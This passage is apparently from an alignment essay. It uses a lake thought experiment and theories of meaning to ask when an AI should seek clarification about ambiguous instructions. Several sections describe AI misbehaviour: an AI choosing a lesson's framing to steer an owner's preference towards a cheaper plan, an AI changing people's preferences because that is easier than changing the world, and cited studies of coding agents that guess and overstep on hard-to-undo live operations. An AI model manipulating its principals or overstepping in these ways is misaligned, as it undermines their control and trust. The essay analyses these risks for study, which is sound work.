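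The owner's "as it is" seems to have broken down in a similar way. The owner assumed that a lake that looks, smells and tests the same is in the same condition, and Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can become apparent when such an assumption fails. The owner wasn't careless, since Shapiro and Roberts hold that words need to be clear in the situations where people normally use them, not in every conceivable case. The instruction was clear enough about draining the lake or filling it with sewage.

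An example by the philosopher Mark Wilson gives a reason to distrust what people later report about their own meaning. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* retells Henry Jackman's version of it. The people of an isolated island call birds "aves", and believe that only aves fly and that all aves are alive. If an islander first sees an aeroplane in the air, he may call it an ave, and decide when it lands that aves need not be alive. If he first finds it after a crash, he sees a hard shell with room for people inside and calls it a house. In both cases he believes he is using his words as he always has. But his life before he saw the aeroplane was the same in both, so nothing in it settled whether "ave" covered aeroplanes.

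Even if the lake owner intended neither regime, they might care a great deal which one was chosen once they understood both. The friend, by contrast, can take any carton because the person who wanted milk would not care which, even if they saw them all. Courts sometimes face the same difficulty as in the lake case. Suppose a will leaves a house to "the mother of my grandson", and it emerges that one woman supplied the egg and another gave birth. The person who wrote the will never chose between them, but both women may want the house. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that existing rules do not settle such cases, so judges have to make a choice.

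### Words that reach further than their speakers' knowledge

According to the deflationary argument, what the owner meant is determined by what was in the owner's mind. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The lake case depends on that separation, because the owner's words may have picked out one regime even though the owner could not have known which.

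Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argues that words often work like this. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a person on Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts as a double on Twin Earth. Putnam holds that the Earth speaker's "water" still referred to H₂O and the double's to XYZ. Someone who points to a glass and calls the contents "water" means whatever is the same liquid as this, and finding out what counts as the same may take a lot of research. Saul Kripke had reached a similar view, that "water" and "gold" refer to the same substance in every possible situation, whatever their users believe about it.

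If Putnam is right, the owner could have meant one regime without having a concept of it. "As it is" involves pointing even more plainly than "water" does. Suppose the lake had been in the first regime for twenty years when the owner spoke. "As it is" might then refer to that condition, including its hidden microbial nature, just as "water" referred to H₂O in 1750. Asking the owner would still not reveal which regime was meant, but the AI could find out by examining the lake.

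This does not work in the original example, because the lake is balanced between the regimes and the owner is pointing at neither. Putnam allows for failed pointing, as when the glass turns out to contain gin. The speaker does not intend the definition to stand in that case, and a fallback condition applies. An obvious fallback for the lake is its appearance, but both regimes satisfy that condition. The owner's words might instead refer to the balance itself, which only plan C preserves.

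Even if the lake had been in the first regime for years, a change of regime might not count as a change in the lake. Putnam's account relies on two samples being the same in their important properties, and Shapiro and Roberts quote his later remark that importance is relative to interests. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The owner's interests might be closer to a swimmer's than to a microbiologist's. Speakers also don't always want what their words refer to. A thirsty visitor to Twin Earth who asks for water will probably be happy with XYZ, whereas most people who buy a gold ring want it to be gold, not just look like gold.

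Speakers can also depend on people who know more to settle what a word refers to, as Putnam did with "elm" and "beech". He calls this the division of linguistic labour, and most people who wear gold rely on it when they use the word "gold". In a similar example from 1979, Tyler Burge describes a man with arthritis who comes to think it has spread to his thigh. A doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge holds that the man had been talking about arthritis all along, because he used the word as a member of a community that already had a standard for it.

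No such standard existed for the regimes, since nobody had named or distinguished them. The AI can tell them apart, so it is an expert of a kind, but an expert on gold also knows which metal people call "gold". The AI doesn't know which regime "as it is" stands for, which is why it wants to ask the owner. If the owner replied, "I mean whatever you think it means", each would be deferring to the other.

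The theory is also controversial where it looks strongest. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the complaint that accounts like Putnam's and Kripke's make reference too easy, and so can't explain how a scientific term can refer to nothing. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, argues that such accounts are incomplete even for natural kinds. For example, they do not fully explain what biologists refer to by "homology", a correspondence like the one between a human arm and a bat's wing. A regime that recurs in many lakes may well be a natural kind, but that doesn't establish that the owner's words referred to it.

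### What Newton could have meant by "mass"

Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that scientific definitions are imprecise, but that this does not normally make a term's reference indeterminate. Imprecision causes problems when two things fit a concept about equally well, as with Newton's concept of mass.

In Einstein's physics, a body has a rest mass $m_0$, which does not depend on its speed. It also has a relativistic mass, its momentum divided by its velocity, which grows as the speed $v$ approaches the speed of light $c$:

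$$m_{\text{rel}} = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

At 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ kg.

Suppose Newton told an AI to accelerate a 1 kg probe to 60% of the speed of light and "keep the mass constant". If he meant rest mass, the AI should leave the probe intact. If he meant relativistic mass, the AI should remove a fifth of the probe, since the remaining 0.8 kg would have a relativistic mass of 1 kg at that speed. Newton could not have told the AI which he meant, because he had one concept of mass where later physicists had two. Nothing in his experience could have forced him to separate them, since even at the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres a second, the two masses of a 1 kg body differ by only about five millionths of a gram.

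Newton's beliefs about mass do not settle the question either. He believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which holds at high speeds only for relativistic mass. At 0.6 of the speed of light, using rest mass gives a momentum that is 20% too low. But he also assumed that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. Someone flying alongside the probe would measure its relativistic mass as 1 kg, not 1.25 kg. Newton defined mass as the quantity of matter, which "arises from its density and volume jointly" in the translation that *most famous equation* (2013) quotes. "Quantity of matter" suggests rest mass, but density times volume gives 1 kg or 1.25 kg depending on which mass is used to calculate the density.

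The philosopher Hartry Field discussed this kind of case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the Newtonians' word "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity, but partially referred to both. In a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes, Thomas Kuhn held instead that Newton's concept and Einstein's refer to different things, because Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. If so, neither modern reading gives what Newton meant.

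Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with an older word, "heavier". Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, and the word fitted both. A 3 kg rock on the Moon has more mass than a 1 kg rock on Earth but weighs about half as much. On Field's account, there is no fact about which rock is heavier in the old sense. A 10 kg rock on the Moon would be determinately heavier than the rock on Earth, since it has more mass and more weight. A word can thus be indeterminate in some cases and definite in others. Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that nobody can draw today. An AI with a better model of the world than ours could be in the same position as those physicists.

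A rival position is that there is always a fact, even if nobody can know it. Timothy Williamson defends this for vague words, and in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field assumes that Williamson would also apply it to the old word "heavier". Field finds the position unbelievable because it ignores the difference between a question nobody can answer and a question with no answer. For example, Einstein and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz agreed that no experiment could establish whether two distant events happened at the same absolute time, but disagreed about whether there was any fact to establish. If Williamson's position extended to the lake, there would be an answer that the AI lacked, but the owner could not supply it either.

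The mass example supports the view that a missing concept is often a practical limit. Physics eventually provided the two concepts and the words for them, and with a good teacher Newton would very likely have learned both. Learning them would have let him express the difference, but it would not have shown which quantity he meant in 1687, because he had not intended one rather than the other.

A question about meaning can lack an answer for reasons unrelated to the limits of human minds. Field discusses an example by Robert Brandom in which an isolated community invents its own symbols, / and \\, for the two square roots of −1. No fact about their mathematics could show even a superhuman translator which symbol matches the $i$ of ordinary textbooks, because the two roots behave in exactly the same way. The choice is harmless there because every calculation works either way, but it matters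 in the probe case, where under one reading the AI removes a fifth of the probe.

A speaker's purpose can sometimes settle which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. If Newton wanted no material to go missing, the AI should preserve the rest mass. If he wanted the moving probe to be no harder to push sideways than it was at rest, the AI should preserve the relativistic mass. The lake owner's known purposes do not help, because swimming, fishing and enjoying the view go equally well under both regimes.

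### What an answer reports after a lesson

Suppose the AI teaches the owner to tell the regimes apart, and the owner then chooses the first. They may be reporting what they had wanted all along, or they may have formed a new preference during the lesson. In the variant where the owner swims every morning and likes the softer water of the first regime, they are probably reporting an existing preference, because the lesson connects a new concept with something they already valued. In the original example there is no softness to recognise, so it is much less clear what the owner could be reporting.

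One way to investigate is to vary the lesson. Let $D$ be everything about the owner before the lesson that could affect their answer, and let $t$ be the lesson the AI gives. The answer is then

$$A = f(D, t).$$

If every fair and accurate lesson leads to the same answer, the answer depends on $D$ alone, and the AI can learn something from it about the owner as they were before the lesson. If the answer changes with $t$, the lesson supplies at least part of it.

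The owner can only have a first lesson once, but the AI could try two versions of it on other people who know and care about lakes much as the owner does. One version could present the first regime as normal and the second as a departure from it, and the other could do the reverse. Suppose 16 of 20 people choose the first regime after the first version, but only 4 of 20 do after the second. The order of the lesson would then largely determine their choice, as it did when the islander met the aeroplane. If 16 people in each group chose the first regime, their choice would seem to come from something they brought to the lesson. It might still not be an intention about lakes, since they could all simply prefer the regime with the pleasanter name.

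It may be unclear whether the owner's meaning has changed. Shapiro and Roberts report Waismann's view that the expression "has the same meaning" is too blurred for many cases like this. In some of them, the owner may be able to say "I have always meant the first regime" or "I have just decided on the first regime" with equal fairness.

Jackman defends temporal externalism, which would make more taught answers count as reports. On this view, the way people use a word later can help determine what it meant earlier. When the islander calls the aeroplane an ave, he helps make it true that "ave" had always covered aeroplanes. If the owner later applied "as it is" only to the first regime, that would likewise help make the first reading correct from the start. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* rejects the view. It argues that the islander's understanding could stay the same in both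 histories only if he already had some unconscious belief that allowed for events that had not yet happened, and that no one has explained how this could work.

Temporal externalism would also make the AI's influence harder to criticise. If the lesson shapes the owner's later use of the words, and that use determines what the owner originally meant, the AI could make its preferred reading correct by teaching it well. Most people would presumably want to distinguish making a reading correct from finding out what the owner had meant.

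The AI could have a reason to use this influence even if nobody designed it to manipulate people. Suppose plan A costs 1 in electricity for the pumps, plan B costs 5, and the owner will value the lake at 10 if it ends up in the regime they prefer after the lesson. The result is worth 9 if they come to prefer the first regime and 5 if they come to prefer the second. An AI that chose its lesson to get the best result would gain 4 by presenting the first regime as normal, and every sentence of the lesson could be true.

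*The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* describes a more general form of this danger. A superintelligent AI whose goal is to make the world match people's preferences might persuade people to be more satisfied with things as they are, because changing their preferences may be easier than changing the world. With the lake, this effect could be hard to notice because the owner has no earlier preference about the regimes that a new one could contradict. Choosing the order of the lesson at random would stop the AI from favouring the cheaper plan, but the owner's answer would still not be a report of an earlier intention.

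The lesson also changes what it means for an answer to be accurate. The 85% threshold for acting on an answer makes sense only if the owner had an intended reading for the answer to match. If there was none, the AI could instead ask whether the owner would still stand by the answer next year, or after hearing the other version of the lesson.

### Rescuing the utility function

People often still know what they value after their concepts change. In the Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if something a person values turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value the new thing as they valued the old one.

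Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that people value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should conclude that warmth is real and consists of this motion, rather than despair that the universe contains only particles and no real warmth. A warm summer would still be better than a cold winter. He thinks people ought to respond this way, but does not claim that logic forces them to. Someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent.

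The rule gives a clear answer when one old concept corresponds to one new one. Yudkowsky recognises that cases where an old concept splits in two are harder. Suppose people had valued "warmth" without distinguishing the heat of a fire from the heat of a chilli pepper. By default, both would count as valuable. But once people saw the difference, they might decide that they had only ever cared about the heat of a fire.

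By default, then, both lake regimes inherit the value of "the lake as it is", as they did under de Blanc's map between ontologies. Plans A and B are each worth 10, whichever regime results, so the AI has no need to ask. This is close to the deflationary view, and it lets the AI value states that the owner never thought about. But it removes the −30 from the table by assumption. That figure represented an owner who would object strongly to one of the regimes if they understood it, and the AI cannot tell from the default rule whether the actual owner is like that.

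People may also value something because of a mistaken belief. Yudkowsky imagines someone who believes that heat is a fluid called caloric, as many scientists once did, and comes to value that fluid. When it turns out not to exist, he thinks they would do better to go back to their original feeling about warmth and work out what it corresponds to than to look for whatever most resembles caloric, such as electricity. Similarly, if the owner wanted to keep the lake as it was because they believed that every lake has one natural balance, the AI should return to what the owner had loved about the lake instead of searching for the regime closest to a "natural balance". In this example the owner loved its clear water and its fish, which leaves both regimes open.

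Yudkowsky also suggests asking what someone would have valued if they had always known the facts and nobody had told them to find those facts upsetting. A person who grew up knowing that heat is moving particles would probably like warm rooms as much as anyone else. This test may work well for heat because nearly every such upbringing leads to the same result. But an owner could have learned about the regimes in many ways while growing up. If they had read a book that described the first regime as the usual state of a healthy lake, they might have wanted to keep that one, while another book might have led them to prefer the second.

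## Asking about consequences and acting without an answer

If no fact about the owner determines which regime they meant by "as it is", the AI may do better to ask the owner what they want to happen. It can ask "Would you mind if the fish died out within thirty years?" without a word for either regime. If it predicts that the fish will survive only in the first regime, the reply is enough for it to choose between plans A and B. People already use experts this way. A patient who has never heard of beta blockers can tell a doctor that they would rather have cold hands than chest pain, and the doctor chooses the drug.

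The argument for asking about consequences is that a hidden difference can hurt people only through its effects, and the effects that matter eventually reach something people have a concept for, such as fish, illness or money. For example, people could object to cholera before they knew that bacteria caused it.

### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues rely on a version of this idea, which they call narrow elicitation. As with the diamond in the vault, the AI only has to answer clear questions that people can already ask. It does not have to explain new concepts, and it may treat events that people cannot understand as random. They think this has a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

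Their reason is that people can leave the hard questions until later. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and able to think for themselves, people can keep learning and eventually decide about things they do not understand today. Borderline cases matter less than one might expect, because a plan that leaves it unclear whether people are still alive has already gone wrong. The AI can reject it without settling what "alive" means.

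Christiano and colleagues also sketch how this could give an AI a goal. A person judges only what happens to them over the next day. They use the AI's answers to compare the versions of themselves that could exist tomorrow, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and pick the one they would most trust to make the next choice. That person picks a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. People far along the chain will have had time to learn about things like microbial regimes, and the AI takes the action it predicts they would like. To do this, it mostly has to keep people safe and keep enough options open for them to act on whatever they decide, and it does not have to predict their views in detail.

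Small mistakes could build up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already face it, as everyone's choices today affect who will choose tomorrow. They also assume that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while an AI pursues complicated plans, and that people do not mind waiting.

The lake shows how much depends on being able to wait. Plan C keeps the lake balanced, so the owner can study the regimes in the meantime. Suppose that plan C is worth 4 if it continues forever, that a year of it followed by a well-informed choice is worth 7, and that the owner has a probability $k$ of understanding the regimes within the year. Waiting is then worth

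$$7k + 4(1-k) = 4 + 3k.$$

The AI loses nothing by waiting even if the owner learns nothing, and if $k$ is one half, it gains 1.5. But if the river ran dry, plan C would no longer be possible, and the lake would settle into one regime before any later owner could say which they preferred.

### Effects that come late or in large numbers

To use the owner's answer about fish, the AI also needs a good forecast of whether the fish will survive. Suppose the owner values the lake at 10 if it still has fish in thirty years and at −30 if it does not. If the fish survive under plan A with probability $q$, plan A is worth $40q - 30$. When $q$ is 0.95, plan A is worth 8, which is better than plan C. When $q$ is 0.8, it is worth 2, and the AI should stay with plan C even though the owner gave a clear answer.

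The owner also needs a reason to believe the forecast. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather AI whose developers have readings for temperature, rain and wind but none for sunshine, so they cannot check its answers about sunshine or directly reward correct ones. Hidden facts sometimes become visible later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In thirty years anyone could check the forecast by counting the fish, but by then the lake's condition will be permanent. Developers could train the AI on old records of other lakes, where they know what happened to the fish. However, the theorems on dishonest agents imply that even perfect feedback on those lakes would not guarantee an honest answer about this one.

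The problem is less serious if the AI chooses a plan for its distant effects. It must then have some way to predict those effects, so there is a prediction to ask about. But an AI that pushed the lake into the second regime just to save electricity might never have considered the fish.

There may also be too many effects to go through one at a time. Suppose the second regime would change 2,000 things about the lake, such as the height of the reeds and the hour when the midges come out, and that the owner would mildly dislike every change, each lowering the regime's value to them by 0.02. No single change is worth asking about, but together they lower the value by 40, the whole difference between the right regime and the wrong one in the original example. The AI could ask about them as a group: "Would you mind a lot of small changes, mostly for the worse?" The owner can answer that, but has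 to trust the AI's estimate of what they would consider worse.

### When later judgement has been altered

Leaving decisions to later selves works only if their judgement is still sound. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. The viewer ate and slept normally during those years, so asking about their safety would not have exposed the manipulation. Narrow elicitation does not cover such manipulation, because it treats anything people cannot model as chance.

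Their tentative remedy assumes that such manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it. Before seeing an advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference among the many they might see, and in almost all the futures that could follow, they think a world full of paperclips would be bad. The AI should therefore follow what the viewer would think on average across the futures that look equally good to them now. In the lake example, the AI might consider a hundred ways the owner could spend the next five years. If the owner came to prefer the first regime in 97 of them, and the second only in the three where the AI had shown them a certain film, the AI should choose the first.

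Averaging can also go wrong because the unusual case is sometimes the healthy one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of atmospheres that slowly drive people mad. If most possible atmospheres did this, ordinary air would look like the exception, and the average opinion would be a mad one. They suggest also preferring conditions like those people are adapted to. Averaging does not help if the owner prefers the first regime in 50 futures and the second in the other 50, which could easily happen if the preference came from whichever lesson the owner happened to receive.

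A regime might even affect the person judging it. Suppose the microbes of the second regime gave off something that made people near the lake placid. Thirty years from now, the owner would sincerely report being content. Christiano and colleagues propose that the people who evaluate a possible future should not be the people living in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. An outside judge would probably doubt the owner's report, since people already have the concept of being drugged.

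### Differences that nobody will notice

In the original example, the regimes do not differ in any consequence the owner can name, even in the long run. One reply is that if the difference never affects anything anyone could care about, the AI may ignore it and take the cheaper of plans A and B. The −30 in the table would then be a mistake.

But people can care about things they never detect. Most people would object to a plan to kidnap their sister and leave a perfect double in her place, even if they would never find out. Christiano and colleagues use a similar doppelganger, and a chair secretly swapped for an identical one, to explain what an AI's answers have to reveal. A chair normally looks the same from one minute to the next because nothing has happened to it. If it looks the same because somebody replaced it with a matching one, that explanation is false, even if nobody could understand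 how the swap worked.

By contrast, "chance" is an acceptable explanation when people expect no further one. If someone asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, the AI may call it random even if tiny machines in his brain tipped him towards seven. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, the listener assumes he learned this and remembered it, so an AI that knew a machine had supplied the answer could not honestly say that he had learned it in school.

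The lake partly resembles both cases. The owner has no beliefs about microbes, so a change of regime could pass as chance. But the owner presumably thinks the lake looks the same because nobody has done anything drastic to it, and either plan A or plan B would make that belief false. The AI cannot explain what it would be changing, but it can ask in plain English, "May I permanently change something about the lake that you will never notice?"

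This can be worth asking even though the reply does not pick a regime. Suppose that half of all owners would not mind, so that plan A is worth 10 to them whatever it does to the microbes. The AI can use plan A for the owners who say they do not mind and plan C for the rest. If everyone answers accurately, it gets an average of

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 7,$$

compared with 4 if it does not ask.

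Some owners who say they do not mind will be wrong, since they are agreeing to something they do not understand. Let $r$ be the probability that an owner who says so would still not mind after learning about the regimes. For an owner who would mind, the AI has in effect chosen a regime blindly, which is worth −10 on average. Plan A is then worth

$$10r - 10(1-r) = 20r - 10,$$

and beats plan C only if $r$ is above 0.7.

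It would be hard to estimate $r$ without teaching some people about the regimes and seeing how they react. This is a problem for the reply that undetectable differences do not matter. An AI may safely ignore a difference that people would not care about even after they understood it, but people's current concepts do not always show which differences those are. Christiano and colleagues mention that deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might require concepts that humans lack. Still, people can already describe most of the undetected things they are known to care about, such as having their real sister back. If one of the regimes contained something that might suffer, the AI could say so without explaining what it was.

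### How reliable an answer has to be

The AI may still get an answer about the regimes themselves, perhaps after an explanation that the owner only half understood. Acting on it beats plan C only above the 85% accuracy threshold, since an answer that is right with probability $p$ is worth $40p - 30$. In general, if the right plan is worth $g$, the wrong plan $b$ and the safe plan $s$, the AI should act on the answer only if

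$$p > \frac{s-b}{g-b}.$$

| Situation | Right plan | Wrong plan | Safe plan | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original lake | 10 | −30 | 4 | 0.85 |
| The wrong regime also poisons a town's wells | 10 | −300 | 4 | 0.98 |
| River water is scarce, so plan C does more harm | 10 | −30 | −10 | 0.50 |
| The wrong regime does no harm | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |

When river water is scarce, any answer better than a coin toss is worth following. When the wrong regime does no harm, the AI could choose by coin toss and still expect 5, so it does not need to wait for an answer.

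Letting the owner say "I don't know" helps a lot. Suppose the owner follows the explanation 60% of the time and answers with 95% accuracy when they do, but guesses when they don't. Their overall accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$, and an AI that acted on every answer would get an expected payoff of only 0.8. If the owner says when they don't follow, the AI can use plan C in those cases and raise its expected payoff to $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 4 = 6.4$.

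### Spotting ambiguity and staying close to normal

Well before language models could hold a conversation, researchers were working on when a machine should stop and ask. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) describe one such problem, inductive ambiguity identification, in which a system should detect when its training examples do not settle how to classify a new case, and ask a person. They retell a story about a neural network that the US army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to detect brightness. A better system would have detected that its training examples included no Soviet tanks under cloud.

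Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK learning, short for "Knows What It Knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and classifies a case only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "don't know", and a person supplies the label. If it starts with eight hypotheses and every correct label eliminates at least one, it will ask at most seven times. Under certain conditions, it makes no critical errors. However, one of the hypotheses has to be correct, and Taylor and colleagues note that efficient methods exist only for simple kinds of hypothesis.

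A KWIK learner in charge of the lake would notice that the hypotheses "the owner wants the first regime" and "the owner wants the second" give plan A different labels. It would ask the owner for the right label, and the owner would guess. The learner would treat the guess as true and discard the hypothesis that conflicts with it. Half the time it would discard the wrong one, and it would never ask about the regimes again. If the owner had meant neither regime, both hypotheses would have been false from the start. So noticing the ambiguity is useful here only if the AI can do something other than ask.

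An AI without an answer could stay close to what is normal. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) lists edge cases that still satisfy the goal as a separate problem from ambiguous test examples. One proposed remedy for such edge cases is a conservative concept, which leaves out highly unusual instances even if they technically fit. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an AI whose goal is to produce smiles would not fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces if it had a conservative concept of a smile. If it also planned conservatively, it would use only methods that resembled the existing causes of smiles, so it might give people heroin but would not invent a new drug. Arbital considers this an improvement on the molecular smiley faces, but not a solution.

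For the lake, the test's result depends on whose concepts define "normal". In the owner's terms, both regimes are normal because the water is clear and has fish. If the lake has been balanced between the regimes for as long as the AI has records, both are abnormal in the AI's terms, and only plan C avoids them. The AI therefore has to apply the test in its own terms before translating anything into the owner's.

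When a definition doesn't settle what a thing is, its history can help. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. Whether the result counts as a strawberry may have no clear answer, but people can ask where it came from. They can trace an ordinary strawberry to a plant, and that plant to a seed from an earlier one, until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. Similarly, the owner could ask whether the lake's future condition came about through rain, streams and seasons or through an AI's intervention. This favours plan C only if pumping in river water counts as ordinary, which it might if the river already floods into the lake most springs.

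### What current systems and guidelines do

Recent research on language models is mostly about when a model should ask, decline to answer or go ahead. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) bases this choice on why a model's possible answers to a question vary. The model should ask the user if they vary because the question has several interpretations, and abstain if they vary because it is getting its facts wrong. The lake example fits neither case, because the variation comes from interpretation but the user cannot resolve it. Models in the study also sometimes cited an ambiguity that wasn't there to explain their own factual confusion, which could puzzle users.

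Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) state the missing assumption in *What Is a Clarification?* Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has the answer Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They define a clarification as a rewording with exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question, and they treat rewordings with the same answer as equivalent. Assuming that every valid answer has at least one clarification, they prove that valid answers and groups of equivalent clarifications match one to one. The answers "the first regime" and "the second regime" have no clarification in the owner's language that the owner could understand.

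Tang and colleagues also built a method, CircleClar, that estimates which answers a particular model can reach. The model proposes an answer, writes a clarification for it, and answers the clarification several times. The method keeps the answer if the model reliably returns to it. "Keep the lake brell" would easily pass, because the AI that reads the clarification is the one that wrote it. The method measures what the model can distinguish, as intended, but the lake AI also needs to know what its owner can distinguish.

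*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers another way to judge a question, scoring it by how far the exchange shifts the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal. If the lake owner never had a goal that covered the regimes, there would be nothing to measure the shift against.

Existing agents often fail at much easier cases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 tasks in running software systems, with incomplete instructions. When the target was unclear, the agents guessed. They were barely more careful when a mistake could do more damage, and they overstepped most often on live operations that were hardest to undo. An agent that behaves this way would be poorly suited to managing a lake that is about to settle permanently.

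A safe outcome also doesn't show that an AI was being cautious. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents received instructions with verbs such as "finalize", which could mean save or send. The model Opus took the safe option and saved, but did not mention the other meaning. In two other cases, agents carried out ambiguous destructive instructions literally. *AgentAbstain* warns against mistaking accidental safety for deliberate caution. The same warning applies to a lake AI that picks plan C because it is cheap.

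Some of these failures come from training that could be improved. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that language models typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time in its question-answering tests, although Claude models asked for clarification more than others did. *ClarEval* (2026) lists several ways coding agents avoid asking a proper question. They may silently assume that "clean up" means deleting rows with missing data, invent a condition such as "the data is sorted", or ask "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details. Training can probably stop most coding agents from asking such vague questions, but a vague question may be the best one the lake AI can ask.

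Developers' published guidelines leave much of this to the model's judgement. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. For the lake, this seems to favour plan C, but only if a change of regime counts as a side effect, and an engineer who compared the water before and after plan A would find no side effect.

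### If every act is ambiguous

An AI that treated every difference in its world model as a possible side effect could hardly do anything. Suppose it tracks 1,000 independent features of the lake, and each one is within its normal range on 99% of days. The probability that all of them are normal on the same day is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one day in 63 years. An AI whose world model was finer than people's in every area would have the same trouble with roads, medicines and dinner. If it made 500 decisions a day, found all of them ambiguous and spent a minute asking about each, its owner would have to answer questions for more than eight hours a day, most of them about things they could not understand.

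Refusing to act does not avoid the problem, because the lake will settle into one of the regimes anyway. Plan C is ambiguous too, because river water pumped at dawn may carry slightly different microbes from water pumped at dusk, and the owner has never expressed a view about that either.

The AI therefore has to ignore most of the distinctions it can make, without being able to ask people which ones. It can reasonably judge a difference by how long it lasts and how far it spreads. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* similarly recommends guardrails based on whether an action can be undone and how much it affects. The difference between dawn water and dusk water might disappear within a week, while the regime will last for good, so the AI should worry about the regime. But plenty of permanent differences are trivial. If a pump scratches a rock at the bottom of the lake, the scratch may be there for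 centuries, and the AI can ignore it only by assuming that nobody would ever mind. It would have to assume the same about every other permanent mark it leaves, including any that people have no words for.
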